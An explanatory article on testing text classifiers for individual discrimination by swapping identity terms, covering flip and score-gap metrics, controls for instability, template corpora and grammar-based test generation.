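# Individual discrimination testing of text classifiers: finding inputs whose prediction changes when only a protected attribute is altered

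## Testing a text classifier by changing one word about a person

Individual discrimination testing checks whether decision-making software treats two cases differently when they differ only in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, gender, religion or country that should not affect the decision. To test a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, testers change only the word that marks the attribute and compare the two outputs. Researchers began doing this with text in about 2018 and now also do it with large language models.

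*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports the scores that two sentences received from a model that estimates how likely an internet comment is to be toxic. "Some people are gay" scored 0.98, and "Some people are straight" scored 0.02. Neither sentence insults anyone, and only the last word differs. "Gay" and "straight" are identity terms, which are words or names that signal a value of a protected attribute. The sentences form a counterfactual pair, two texts that differ only in their identity terms.

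### From text to score to label

A typical text classifier takes in text and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to belong to some category. A threshold then turns the score into a label. Garg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so a comment scoring 0.51 is labeled toxic and one scoring 0.49 is not. The two scores in the gay/straight pair fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the label changes. Such a change is a flip, and the absolute difference between the two scores, here 0.96, is the score gap.

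The scores of a pair can differ considerably without the label flipping. The same model gave toxicity scores of 0.46 to "Some people are Muslim", 0.28 to "Some people are Jewish" and 0.04 to "Some people are Christian". At a threshold of 0.5, all three are labelled non-toxic. Lowering the threshold to 0.4, with no change to the model, makes the Muslim sentence toxic and leaves the other two labels the same.

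How much this matters depends on what people do with the output. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, imagined a model that gives too high a score to any comment containing "gay". If a website deleted every comment above a threshold, its users would find it harder to discuss subjects where the word comes up naturally. But if moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the website might publish those comments sooner and delay everyone else's.

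Toxicity and sentiment classifiers appear often in this research. Toxicity classifiers help websites moderate comments, and a toxic comment is usually defined as one rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) described Google Jigsaw's Perspective API as perhaps the most widely used toxicity classifier in industry at the time, with The New York Times among its users. Sentiment classifiers estimate whether a text, such as a film review, expresses a favourable or unfavourable attitude. In *BiasFinder*, Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021) list politics, finance and healthcare among the fields that use them. They worry that a text's predicted sentiment could change from positive to negative when "I am an Asian man" becomes "I am a black woman".

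### How the training data produce the gap

Nobody wrote a rule that "gay" is an abusive word. A classifier of this kind gets its behaviour from examples that people have labelled, and in the examples behind the early toxicity models the word kept bad company. Dixon and colleagues worked with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and found "gay" in 3% of the toxic ones but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of all the comments were toxic. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the one that matters to a classifier:

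P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports a direct count that agrees with this. Of the 159,686 comments in the dataset, 868 contained "gay", and 57.4% of those were labeled toxic. The share was 34.4% for "homosexual", 21.6% for "Mexican" and 13.1% for "black".

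So on this data, a program that called every comment containing "gay" toxic would be right more often than wrong. Training pushes a model towards this shortcut because it lowers the model's errors on the examples. To learn to tell the insult from the ordinary use, a model needs many ordinary uses, and the dataset held only about 370 harmless comments with the word. The problem is worse for short comments. Toxic comments tend to be short, and the imbalance was greatest among short comments, as *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) notes of the earlier Wikipedia work. A four-word sentence like "Some people are gay" also gives the model very little else to base its score on.

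Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. Dixon and colleagues retrained their model with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, chosen to even out the skew for the worst-affected identity terms. As a control, they instead added the same number of randomly chosen passages. On artificial sentences full of identity terms, the chance that a random toxic sentence received a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one was 0.952 for the original model, 0.960 after the balancing and 0.946 for the control. The differences are small, but only the balanced data improved on the original model.

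### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

We can describe what is wrong with the 0.98 and the 0.02 in terms of group fairness or individual fairness. Group fairness requires a statistic, such as an error rate or the share of people who get a loan, to be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires that similar cases receive similar decisions.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued for individual fairness by showing that treatment can be plainly unfair even when groups receive equal shares. A firm under audit might interview plenty of minority candidates without taking care to invite the strongest ones, then cite the poor results as a reason not to hire from that group. Under their own rule, the decisions for any two people may differ by no more than the distance between them, using a measure of distance set for the task. They called the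 availability of this measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

Changing one word is an easy way to avoid that difficulty. The tester sets the distance between the two texts of a counterfactual pair to zero and does not define a distance for any other pair.

A program can satisfy either kind of fairness while failing the other. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes an imaginary bank program that lends to a random 30% of its purple applicants and to the richest 30% of its green ones. It lends to the same share of each group but applies different rules to them. With text, Garg and colleagues point out, two identity terms may occur in different contexts. A model could correctly classify the texts in the data that contain each term, and so have equal error rates, but still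 make mistakes when the terms are swapped. A model may also give the same answer within every pair but make far more mistakes in the contexts typical of one group.

Papers on word swaps often use a third name, counterfactual fairness, but that term covers more than a word swap tests. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour therefore overcharges them without looking at race. If a tester changes the race on the application form but leaves the car red, the price stays the same and the insurer passes. The insurer would fail under Kusner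 and colleagues' definition, because the car might have been another colour had the driver's race been different. Their definition requires carrying the change through to everything the attribute influences, which takes a model of what causes what. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) observes that without those causal connections, counterfactual fairness can't be distinguished from individual fairness.

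The simplest edit is to swap one word in the text. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this version is narrower than the general idea. Turning "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", for example, means changing the place of worship as well as the group. They also see an advantage in swapping words. Social scientists have objected that race is a social construct, so bound up with a person's life that it may make no sense to ask what the same person would be like with another race. Word swaps avoid this problem because anyone can replace a word in a sentence and see exactly what has changed.

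### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers arrived at the same test while working on a different problem. Ordinary testing requires a test oracle, a way of knowing the correct output for a given input, and often there is none. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a large network. Checking that a route is the shortest may be as hard as finding it. But if the roads run both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. An engineer who doesn't know the true distance can still run the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, the program has a fault.

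A rule of this sort, about how the outputs for related inputs should compare, is a metamorphic relation. The procedure, which *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) lays out in steps, carries over to text easily:

1. State the relation, for instance that exchanging one identity term for another must not change the label.
2. Take a first text and run the classifier on it. An existing text in this role is a seed text.
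3. Make a second text from the first by substitution and run the classifier on that.
4. Check the two outputs against the relation.

Whether a new comment is toxic is a matter of judgement, and paying people to label thousands of comments is expensive. Comparing a classifier's outputs for two versions of a comment doesn't require those labels. Asyrofi and colleagues wrote the fairness requirement for sentiment classifiers as a metamorphic relation, under which two texts that differ only in protected features must receive the same predicted sentiment.

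If changing the word changes the label, at least one of the two labels is wrong, assuming that both texts deserve the same one, but the test does not show which. If the labels match, both may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every text harmless passes every test of this kind, even though it is useless for detecting harmful texts.

A tester who has settled on one definition of fairness, that the two outputs in a pair must match, already has a test oracle. In general, the oracle problem is harder for fairness than for ordinary software because fairness has many definitions and some of them conflict, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers.

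### From tables to text

The first tools built on this idea tested classifiers of tabular data. In 2017 Galhotra and colleagues released Themis, which needs only a list of a program's input fields and their possible values. It generates records, changes a protected field such as gender, and counts how often the decision changes. They applied it to 20 classifiers built from census and credit data, 12 of them designed to be fair. One was a decision tree designed to avoid gender discrimination. It gave men and women the favourable outcome at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart, but changing the gender flipped its decision for 11.27% of records. Both figures are possible if the flips mostly cancelled out, with the decision favouring one gender in roughly 5.9% of records and the other in 5.4%.

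Themis picks its records at random, which is slow if discriminatory records are concentrated in a few small parts of the input space. In *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) defined a discriminatory input as a record whose outcome can change when only its protected fields are altered. Their tool, Aequitas, begins with random sampling. If 1% of all records are discriminatory, 300 random draws have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. From each one it finds, the tool adds or subtracts one in some unprotected field, such as hours worked, and tests again. This approach assumes that a classifier behaves much the same for similar records, so that a discriminatory record has others nearby. On six classifiers that predict income from US census data, up to 70% of the records Aequitas generated were discriminatory. Because the tool deliberately searches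 for such records, that figure measures how well the search works, not the share of people whom the classifier would treat unfairly, which Udeshi and colleagues estimate separately by uniform random sampling.

Almost every step of this is harder with text. A comment has no column for gender as a table does, so somebody has to decide which words indicate a protected attribute. Dixon and colleagues drew up their list of 51 identity terms by hand, and any group missing from the list goes untested. The terms also describe the people a comment mentions rather than the person who wrote it, because the classifier's developers seldom know anything about the writer.

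Text also has no neighbouring value one step up or down, as a number does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, noted that earlier tools worked only on simple structured data. They extended the search to text by using the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input.

Texts also vary in length, while every record in a table has the same fields. With a list of 50 terms, a comment that mentions one of them has 49 possible variants, and a comment with three mentions has 124,999 if each can be replaced freely. Longer texts are also more likely to stop making sense after a substitution, so Garg and colleagues restricted their main measurements to comments of at most ten words or word-like units. Even a short passage may need several changes at once. Asyrofi and colleagues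 show a film review in which "Jake" becomes "Julia", and "his" and "he" must change too for the review to make sense. Swapping gendered words without checking the context can produce sentences like "He gives birth", an example from Zhang and colleagues.

The meaning of an identity term also depends on the words around it. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scores the first higher is arguably right. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, meaning that the two texts deserve different labels and a changed prediction is not an error. A tester can therefore treat a changed prediction as an error only when both texts deserve the same label, and deciding which pairs meet that condition again takes human judgement.

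## What counts as a discriminatory flip

Even when both texts of a pair clearly deserve the same label, researchers disagree about how far apart a classifier's two outputs must be to count as discrimination, and about how to combine many comparisons into one figure. For the sentence "Some people are ...", Garg and colleagues reported toxicity scores of 0.98 for "gay", 0.46 for "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish", 0.04 for "Christian" and 0.02 for "straight". A tester can get a flip rate of zero, 100% or several values in between from these scores, depending on the threshold, the terms compared and the way of counting.

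### A changed label or a changed score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a strict definition based on labels. Write D(x) for the label that the classifier gives to a text x. Then x is a discriminatory input if there is another text x′ that meets three conditions:

1. At least one protected word differs: xₚ ≠ x′ₚ for some protected position p.
2. Every other word is the same: x_q = x′_q for every unprotected position q.
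3. The labels differ: D(x) ≠ D(x′).

At a threshold of 0.5, the "gay" and "straight" sentences meet all three conditions, so both are discriminatory inputs. The "Muslim" and "Christian" sentences meet only the first two, but would meet the third at a threshold of 0.4. Chen and colleagues' survey lists the same three conditions under the name "causal fairness".

Garg and colleagues define fairness by the score instead and allow some tolerance. Let f(x) be the score and Φ(x) the set of all texts that the tester generates from x by substitution. A classifier is fair with tolerance ε if

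|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x).

The pair with the largest gap determines the result, so the five sentences pass only if ε is at least 0.96, and the three about religion pass only if it is at least 0.42. Garg and colleagues did not choose a value for ε and reported average gaps, so a tester who wants a pass or a fail has to choose a value and justify it.

A pair can pass either test and fail the other. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 produce a flip at a threshold of 0.5, but they differ by only 0.02, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. The "Muslim" and "Christian" sentences produce no flip at that threshold, but their scores differ by 0.42. Passing the tolerant test guarantees unchanged labels at every threshold only if the tolerance ε is zero.

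Label flips matter most to a website that deletes comments automatically, while score gaps matter most to one whose moderators read comments in order of score. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) reviews 146 papers and advises using at least one measure based on labels and one based on scores. All six counterfactual measures it classifies use scores, while 13 of the 16 group measures use labels.

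The two definitions also come with different ways of making x′. Garg and colleagues exchange two terms wherever they occur, so "Muslims outnumber Christians here" becomes "Christians outnumber Muslims here". Zhang, Wang and colleagues check a text by replacing one protected word at a time, which would give "Christians outnumber Christians here". Their definition allows several protected words to change together, so this procedure can miss a text whose prediction flips only when two of them change.

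### From many swaps to one figure

Garg and colleagues average the score gaps for a text over all its generated partners:

gap(x) = (1/|Φ(x)|) × Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|, summed over every x′ in Φ(x)

The figure for a whole dataset is the mean over all texts that have at least one partner. Treat the five identity terms as the complete list, so that each sentence has four partners. The averages for two of the sentences are:

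- "Muslim": (0.52 + 0.18 + 0.42 + 0.44) / 4 = 0.390
- "Christian": (0.94 + 0.42 + 0.24 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.405

The "Christian" sentence has the larger gap, although the classifier rates it as almost harmless. An absolute difference shows that a sentence scores differently from its partners but not whether it scores higher or lower. Averaging the signed difference f(x) − f(x′) preserves the direction.

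| Sentence ends in | Score | Label at 0.5 | Label at 0.4 | Average gap | Average signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | toxic | toxic | 0.780 | +0.780 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | non-toxic | toxic | 0.390 | +0.130 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | non-toxic | non-toxic | 0.345 | −0.095 |
| Christian | 0.04 | non-toxic | non-toxic | 0.405 | −0.395 |
| straight | 0.02 | non-toxic | non-toxic | 0.420 | −0.420 |

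The five sentences form ten pairs. Four pairs flip at a threshold of 0.5 and six flip at 0.4, but the gaps don't depend on the threshold.

Other summaries of the same scores give different results. The average gap over the ten pairs is 0.47, the standard deviation of the five scores is 0.35, and their range, the highest minus the lowest, is 0.96. If 49 terms scored 0.02 and a fiftieth scored 0.98, the average gap over all pairs would be only 0.04, but the range would still be 0.96. Because averages understate a problem that affects few groups, Czarnowska and colleagues recommend also reporting the result for each group.

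They also argue that a measure should not increase just because the tester adds groups. The ten gaps above sum to 4.68. Dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.47, but dividing by the number of terms gives 0.94, which tends to rise as more terms are added. They found normalisation faults in three group measures, including two influential ones from Dixon and colleagues.

A flip count also leaves out the direction of the change. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a positive switch rate, the share of originally negative outcomes that become positive, and a negative switch rate for the reverse. If toxic is the positive outcome and all ten pairs are run in both directions at a threshold of 0.5, four of the 16 swaps that start from a non-toxic sentence end in a toxic one, so the positive switch rate is 25%. All four swaps that start from the toxic sentence end in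 a non-toxic one, so the negative switch rate is 100%.

With few test sentences, even the direction of a measured bias may be unreliable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, measured the average signed difference between a sentiment classifier's outputs for "actor" and "actress". They deliberately kept only test sentences on which the swap made almost no difference. Two sentences remained, and their average was slightly negative. They then generated 141,780 similar sentences by replacing up to three other words, and the average became positive.

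### Measuring sensitivity without a swap

A swap tests only the replacements on the tester's list. Krishna, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, instead use the classifier's gradients, here the slopes of its scores with respect to the protected words. A neural network receives each word as a row of numbers, called an embedding, so each score has a slope with respect to each number. Their measure, accumulated prediction sensitivity, is

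P = wᵀJv, where J(k, i) = |∂fₖ(x)/∂xᵢ|.

J is a table of slopes with one row per class k and one column per input number i. The weights in w determine how much each class counts, and the weights in v determine how much each input number counts. The weights in each set are non-negative and sum to one, so P is a weighted average of the slopes. In one version, v gives equal weight to the gendered words in the text and zero weight to every other word.

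Krishna and colleagues prove that if the output does not depend on the protected words, their slopes are zero and so is P. This condition is the requirement of a swap test: changing the protected words must leave the output unchanged. Krishna and colleagues present the result as a link to statistical parity, which in Chen and colleagues' survey means that groups receive favourable outcomes at equal rates. However, a classifier that ignores the protected words can still violate statistical parity.

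The second result concerns Dwork and colleagues' rule that outputs may differ by no more than a constant L times the distance between the inputs. If one input number changes by a small amount Δ, the rule implies that the change in any score divided by Δ is at most L. As Δ shrinks towards zero, this ratio becomes a slope, so no slope in J exceeds L, and neither does their weighted average P.

A small P does not rule out a flip, however, because slopes describe tiny changes and going from "gay" to "straight" is a jump. Garg and colleagues' classifier also converts an unbounded raw score to a value f between 0 and 1, using a function whose slope is f(1 − f). That slope is 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 for the "gay" sentence and 0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.25 for the "Muslim" one. If the raw score depended equally strongly on the identity term in both sentences, P would be about 13 times smaller for the "gay" sentence,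 even though its average gap is by far the larger.

Krishna and colleagues compared the two approaches with human opinion. They took 900 texts that the classifier had misclassified from each of two datasets, one of biographies labelled by occupation and one of online comments labelled for toxicity. They asked at least three people per text whether the prediction looked biased with respect to gender. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure perfectly separated the biased predictions from the unbiased ones.

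| Measure | Correlation, biographies | Correlation, comments |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap after a gender swap | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| P, weights from a list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| P, weights from a model that predicts gender | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| The same, multiplied by the word embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

When both use a word list, the gradient measure performs only slightly better than the score gap. Most of the improvement comes from using a second model to find words that suggest gender without stating it (one of the paper's examples is "volleyball"), rather than from the gradient itself. None of the correlations is high, and the annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

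Krishna and colleagues add that the absolute value of P is hard to interpret, so it is useful mainly for comparing two models with the same inputs and labels. Computing P also requires access to the model's gradients, whereas a swap test requires only its outputs.

### How the word list changes the result

There are three common ways to decide which replacements count. Under an any-swap rule, a text is discriminatory if at least one replacement flips its label, as in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' definition. An average-swap rule measures the share of all replacements that flip the label, or the average gap, as Garg and colleagues do. A fixed-opposite rule pairs each text with one counterpart. For example, Krishna and colleagues turn "She practices dentistry" into "He practices dentistry".

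| Rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any swap, all five terms | 5 of 5 sentences | 5 of 5 sentences |
| Average swap, all five terms | 4 of 10 pairs | 6 of 10 pairs |
| Any swap, religious terms only | 0 of 3 sentences | 3 of 3 sentences |
| Average swap, religious terms only | 0 of 3 pairs | 2 of 3 pairs |
| Fixed opposite, "gay" and "straight" | flip | flip |
| Fixed opposite, "Muslim" and "Christian" | no flip | flip |

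If every term can replace every other, the any-swap rule counts either all of the sentences as discriminatory or none of them. One sentence with a different label is enough for all of them to count, including those the classifier labels correctly.

Adding one word to the tester's list can therefore reverse the test result. Garg and colleagues also tested a classifier that replaced a set of identity terms with one placeholder. It gave the "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" sentences 0.61 each, so at a threshold of 0.5 it classified all four as toxic and none flipped. "Christian" was not in the replaced set, and that sentence scored 0.16. Adding "Christian" to the tester's list raises the any-swap rate from 0 of 4 sentences to 5 of 5, and the pair rate from 0 of 6 to 4 of 10.

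Long lists raise the any-swap rate even when each swap is very unlikely to cause a flip. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' list for the attribute "country" has 160 values, so a text that names one country has 159 possible replacements. Suppose each replacement has a 0.1% chance of flipping the label, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flip is then

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁹ ≈ 0.147, or about 15%.

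For an attribute with only two values, the same 0.1% chance of a flip would make 0.1% of texts discriminatory. A classifier equally sensitive to country and gender would therefore look almost 150 times worse on country.

The flips are unlikely to be independent, because all 159 versions share the rest of the text, and a text near the threshold may flip for many countries at once. Without independence, an average flip chance of 0.1% per swap means that the share of texts that flip for at least one country can range from 0.1%, if the same texts flip for every country, to 15.9%, if no text flips for more than one.

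The number of inputs that flip under at least one swap isn't enough to determine how often a single swap causes a flip. Before altering any other words, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 22 to 33 discriminatory inputs among each 1,000 comments that mentioned a country, depending on the dataset and the type of neural network. If each comment named one country, the average chance of a flip per swap could be as low as 0.014% or as high as 3.3%.

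The best rule depends on the purpose. A developer who wants faulty examples to retrain on can use the any-swap rule, since one flip is enough to expose a fault. The average-swap rule is safer for comparing classifiers, or attributes with lists of different lengths. Using a fixed opposite takes little computation and is easy to explain, but religion and nationality have no natural opposites, and a pair of names may differ in more than the group they suggest. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) uses two names per group to separate the effect of a particular name from the effect of the group.

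### Flips that an unrelated edit would also cause

A label may flip because the classifier reacts to the identity term, or because the text's score is so close to the threshold that almost any edit would change the label. For example, at a threshold of 0.45, the label of the "Muslim" sentence would flip if changing "Some" to "Certain" lowered its score by 0.02.

It is easy to find texts whose predicted label flips when one word is replaced by a synonym. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started with 872 sentences from a sentiment dataset. For each one, they changed at most two words to look for a similar sentence whose predicted sentiment would flip when a single word was replaced by a listed synonym, such as "film" by "movie". They succeeded for 94% to 96% of the sentences on five ordinary classifiers. Because the search looked for the worst case, this is not the rate for typical sentences. Some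 of the synonyms were also loose, such as "unhealthy" for "bad". Human annotators judged that 71% of the constructed sentences kept their sentiment after the synonym swap, compared with 85% of the originals.

Testers can control for general instability by also swapping words unrelated to a protected attribute in the same texts and checking whether the identity swaps cause more flips than these neutral swaps.

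Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 large language models making decisions in ten fields, including hiring and lending. They estimated a baseline from 300 pairs of inputs that differed only in punctuation or in one synonym, such as "significant" and "substantial". The decision flipped in about 5% of those pairs. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, and no more than 4.7% in any field. Without the baseline, readers might have taken the 2.2% as evidence of discrimination. However, the baseline may be too high, which could hide a real effect, because a synonym can slightly change the strength of the evidence in a case and a name should not.

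Basu and Chakraborty also describe a second control, with 20 random word substitutions in each text. They count a win when the result of the targeted swap (1 for a flip, 0 for none) exceeds the average result of the random ones, and they treat a win rate above 55% as confirming a systematic effect. As written, this criterion is far too demanding, because a text that does not flip can never be a win, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. The highest flip rate they report for any field is 22.6%, for swaps of an analyst's credentials in finance. Comparing the flip rates for targeted and random swaps on the same texts would avoid the problem.

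A fair comparison needs as many neutral swaps as identity swaps, and of the same kind. If a text counts as discriminatory when swapping in any one of 159 countries flips its prediction, the control should also allow 159 neutral replacements. Otherwise, the identity swaps could flip more texts just because there are more of them to try. Rare words can also affect a classifier's output simply because they are rare. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes one control with a rare word and another with a sham attribute.

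The direction of the flips also helps show whether general instability caused them. If it did, flips towards "toxic" and towards "non-toxic" should be about equally common. If changing "straight" to "gay" flips 20 predictions and 18 of them become "toxic", chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 2,500 tries. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a signed test of this sort, but warn that opposite effects in different cases may cancel out. The test is especially important for language models, which may change their answer even when the input stays the same.

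A flip near the threshold is still harmful, because the website deletes one comment and keeps the other. The control helps a developer decide whether to improve the classifier's handling of identity terms or its general stability.

### Equal pairs and equal error rates

A classifier can pass every swap test and still make more errors on one group, or have equal error rates and fail the swaps, as Garg and colleagues point out. The group requirement they have in mind is equality of odds:

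P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

Here Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the correct label, and A is the group the text mentions. A label of 1 means toxic. The classifier must have the same true positive rate (the share of toxic comments it labels toxic) and the same true negative rate (the share of harmless comments it labels harmless) for each group.

In a hypothetical dataset, "gay" appears only in comments about marriage law and "straight" only in comments about dating, with 100 comments of each kind, half of them toxic. One classifier labels all 200 correctly but mislabels any comment in which a term appears with the other topic. Its error rate is zero for both groups, but every prediction flips when the tester swaps the terms. A second classifier ignores the terms and labels every dating comment correctly and every marriage comment incorrectly. None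 of its predictions flip, but its error rate is 0% for comments containing "straight" and 100% for comments containing "gay".

Garg and colleagues measured a milder version of this. Their original classifier had an average score gap of 0.140 on short non-toxic comments, while the version with the placeholder had a gap of zero for the terms it replaced. The average difference in true negative rates between identity terms also fell, from 0.084 to 0.039. But the difference in true positive rates rose from 0.082 to 0.114, so the classifier's success at catching toxic comments depended more on which group they mentioned.

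Kusner and colleagues argue that criteria based purely on statistical independence can't show how unfairness arises. Unequal error rates, for example, might come from the identity terms, the topics that accompany them or careless labelling of one group's comments. But if a classifier always gives the same output for the same text, only the changed word can cause a label to flip in a counterfactual pair.

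## Tests on invented sentences: templates and grammars

The surest way to get two texts that differ only in an identity term is to invent them. Testers usually write a template, a sentence with blanks such as "[person] feels [emotion]", and have a program fill the blanks from word lists. A few templates yield thousands of sentences, and every identity term appears in the same contexts.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

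Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote one of the earliest collections of this kind, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. It has 11 templates. Seven contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [person] was [emotion]", and four are neutral, as in "I saw [person] in the market". The blank for the person takes 60 values. Forty are first names, ten for each combination of gender and race (African American or European American), such as Latisha, Jamel, Katie and Josh. The other 20 are phrases that form ten pairs, such as "my daughter" and "my son". The blank for the emotion takes 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. That makes

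7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus to test 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition. Each system scored tweets from 0 to 1, either for the intensity of one emotion or for how positive the tweet was. The teams had to run their systems on the corpus too, but they learned its purpose only after the competition, so they couldn't tune their systems to pass. Since the systems return scores, the test measures differences in score rather than flipped predictions.

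For race, they compared the average score over the 20 African American names with the average over the 20 European American names for each of the 144 combinations of template and emotion word. For gender, they compared names in the same way and also compared ten pairs of phrases, which gives 11 × 144 = 1,584 comparisons per system. The table counts the systems whose average difference was statistically significant.

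| Score predicted | Systems | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Positive sentiment | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

The racial pattern is more consistent. Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness, and less joy, when the sentence contained an African American name. The average gaps were small, at 0.03 or less for systems with a significant difference, though the largest gap for any single pair was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether small but consistent gaps do any harm, because that depends on how people use the scores.

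A system missing from the "higher" columns may still be sensitive to gender. On anger, the 12 systems without a significant gender difference had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, compared with 0.02 or less for the systems with a significant difference. The 12 systems reacted more strongly to the gendered words, but their scores rose in some sentences and fell in others, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Most of these 12 also did badly on the ordinary tweets.

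One of the 219 systems, a simple baseline, learned only from the words in the competition's training tweets. It also showed small gender and race differences, so the tweets carried some bias. But its race differences varied by less than 0.002 across the corpus, compared with up to 0.15 for other systems. This suggests that much of the racial difference came from sources other than the tweets, perhaps the word lists and pretrained components that many teams added.

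### Templates with a known right answer

The artificial sentences on which Dixon and colleagues tested their toxicity model also came from templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, describe a later version, which Jigsaw uses to check the Perspective API. Five of its templates contain an identity term:

- "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]"
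- "You are a [adjective] [identity]"
- "Being [identity] is [adjective]"
- "[verb] [identity]"
- "I am [identity]" or "I hate [identity]"

They produce about 75,700 sentences, and 72,000 of them come from the first template, so any average over the whole set is close to the result for that template.

The adjective or verb settles whether a sentence is toxic, so the tester knows the right label and can count errors. Dixon and colleagues compare the false positive rate for each identity term i (the share of harmless sentences with that term that the classifier calls toxic) with the rate for the whole set, and add up the differences:

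Σ |FPR − FPRᵢ|, summed over all identity terms

They do the same for false negatives, the toxic sentences that the classifier misses. These are measures of group fairness, but on template data, a difference in error rates between two terms also shows that some predictions flip when one term replaces the other, because every term appears in the same sentences with the same correct labels. Equal error rates don't rule out flips, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out.

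Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, included fairness among the ten abilities to test in a general method called CheckList. For each ability, the tester can write simple sentences with known labels, or change inputs in ways that should either keep the label the same or move the output in a known direction. The CheckList software fills in templates using built-in lists of nationalities, religions, genders and sexualities, and a language model suggests words for the other blanks.

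CheckList's label-preserving changes also work on existing text, and the results on airline tweets show why a control is useful. Replacing one person's name with another, such as "Sharon" with "Erin", changed the predicted sentiment in 2.4% of tests on Microsoft's commercial service, 15.1% on Google's and 9.1% on Amazon's. Ribeiro and colleagues also replaced neutral words, such as "the" with "our", which changed 9.4%, 16.2% and 12.4% of the predictions, respectively. All three services were therefore less sensitive to names than to words that carry no sentiment. The names also didn't represent different groups, so these tests measure instability rather than any effect of race or gender.

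### ASTRAEA: sentences from a grammar

A template varies only the words in a sentence, but a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with words or further symbols, can also vary the sentence's structure. Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay built a testing tool on this idea in *ASTRAEA* in the early 2020s. The toy grammar below is much smaller than theirs but works the same way. The vertical bar means "or".

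- Sentence → Person feels Emotion
- Person → Occupation | Name
- Occupation → the CEO | the cleaner | the farmer
- Name → Tia | Mark
- Emotion → enraged | excited

To produce a sentence, the program starts from "Sentence" and applies rules until only words remain:

Sentence → Person feels Emotion → Occupation feels Emotion → the CEO feels Emotion → the CEO feels enraged

To make the second sentence of the pair, the tool goes back to where it chose an occupation, picks a different one and keeps every other choice, which gives "the cleaner feels enraged". The real grammar for sentiment has 48 rules and 237 words and phrases. A graduate student wrote the first of the tool's grammars in 30 to 45 minutes, and it can generate about 139,500 sentences.

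ASTRAEA covers three tasks, each with its own rule for comparing the two outputs.

| Task | What the system does | A pair passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Labels a text positive, negative or neutral | Both texts get the same label |
| Coreference resolution | Finds the words that refer to the same person | The system resolves both texts in the same way |
| Masked-word prediction | Estimates which word fills a blank | The probability of "his" differs by at most τ, and so does that of "her" |

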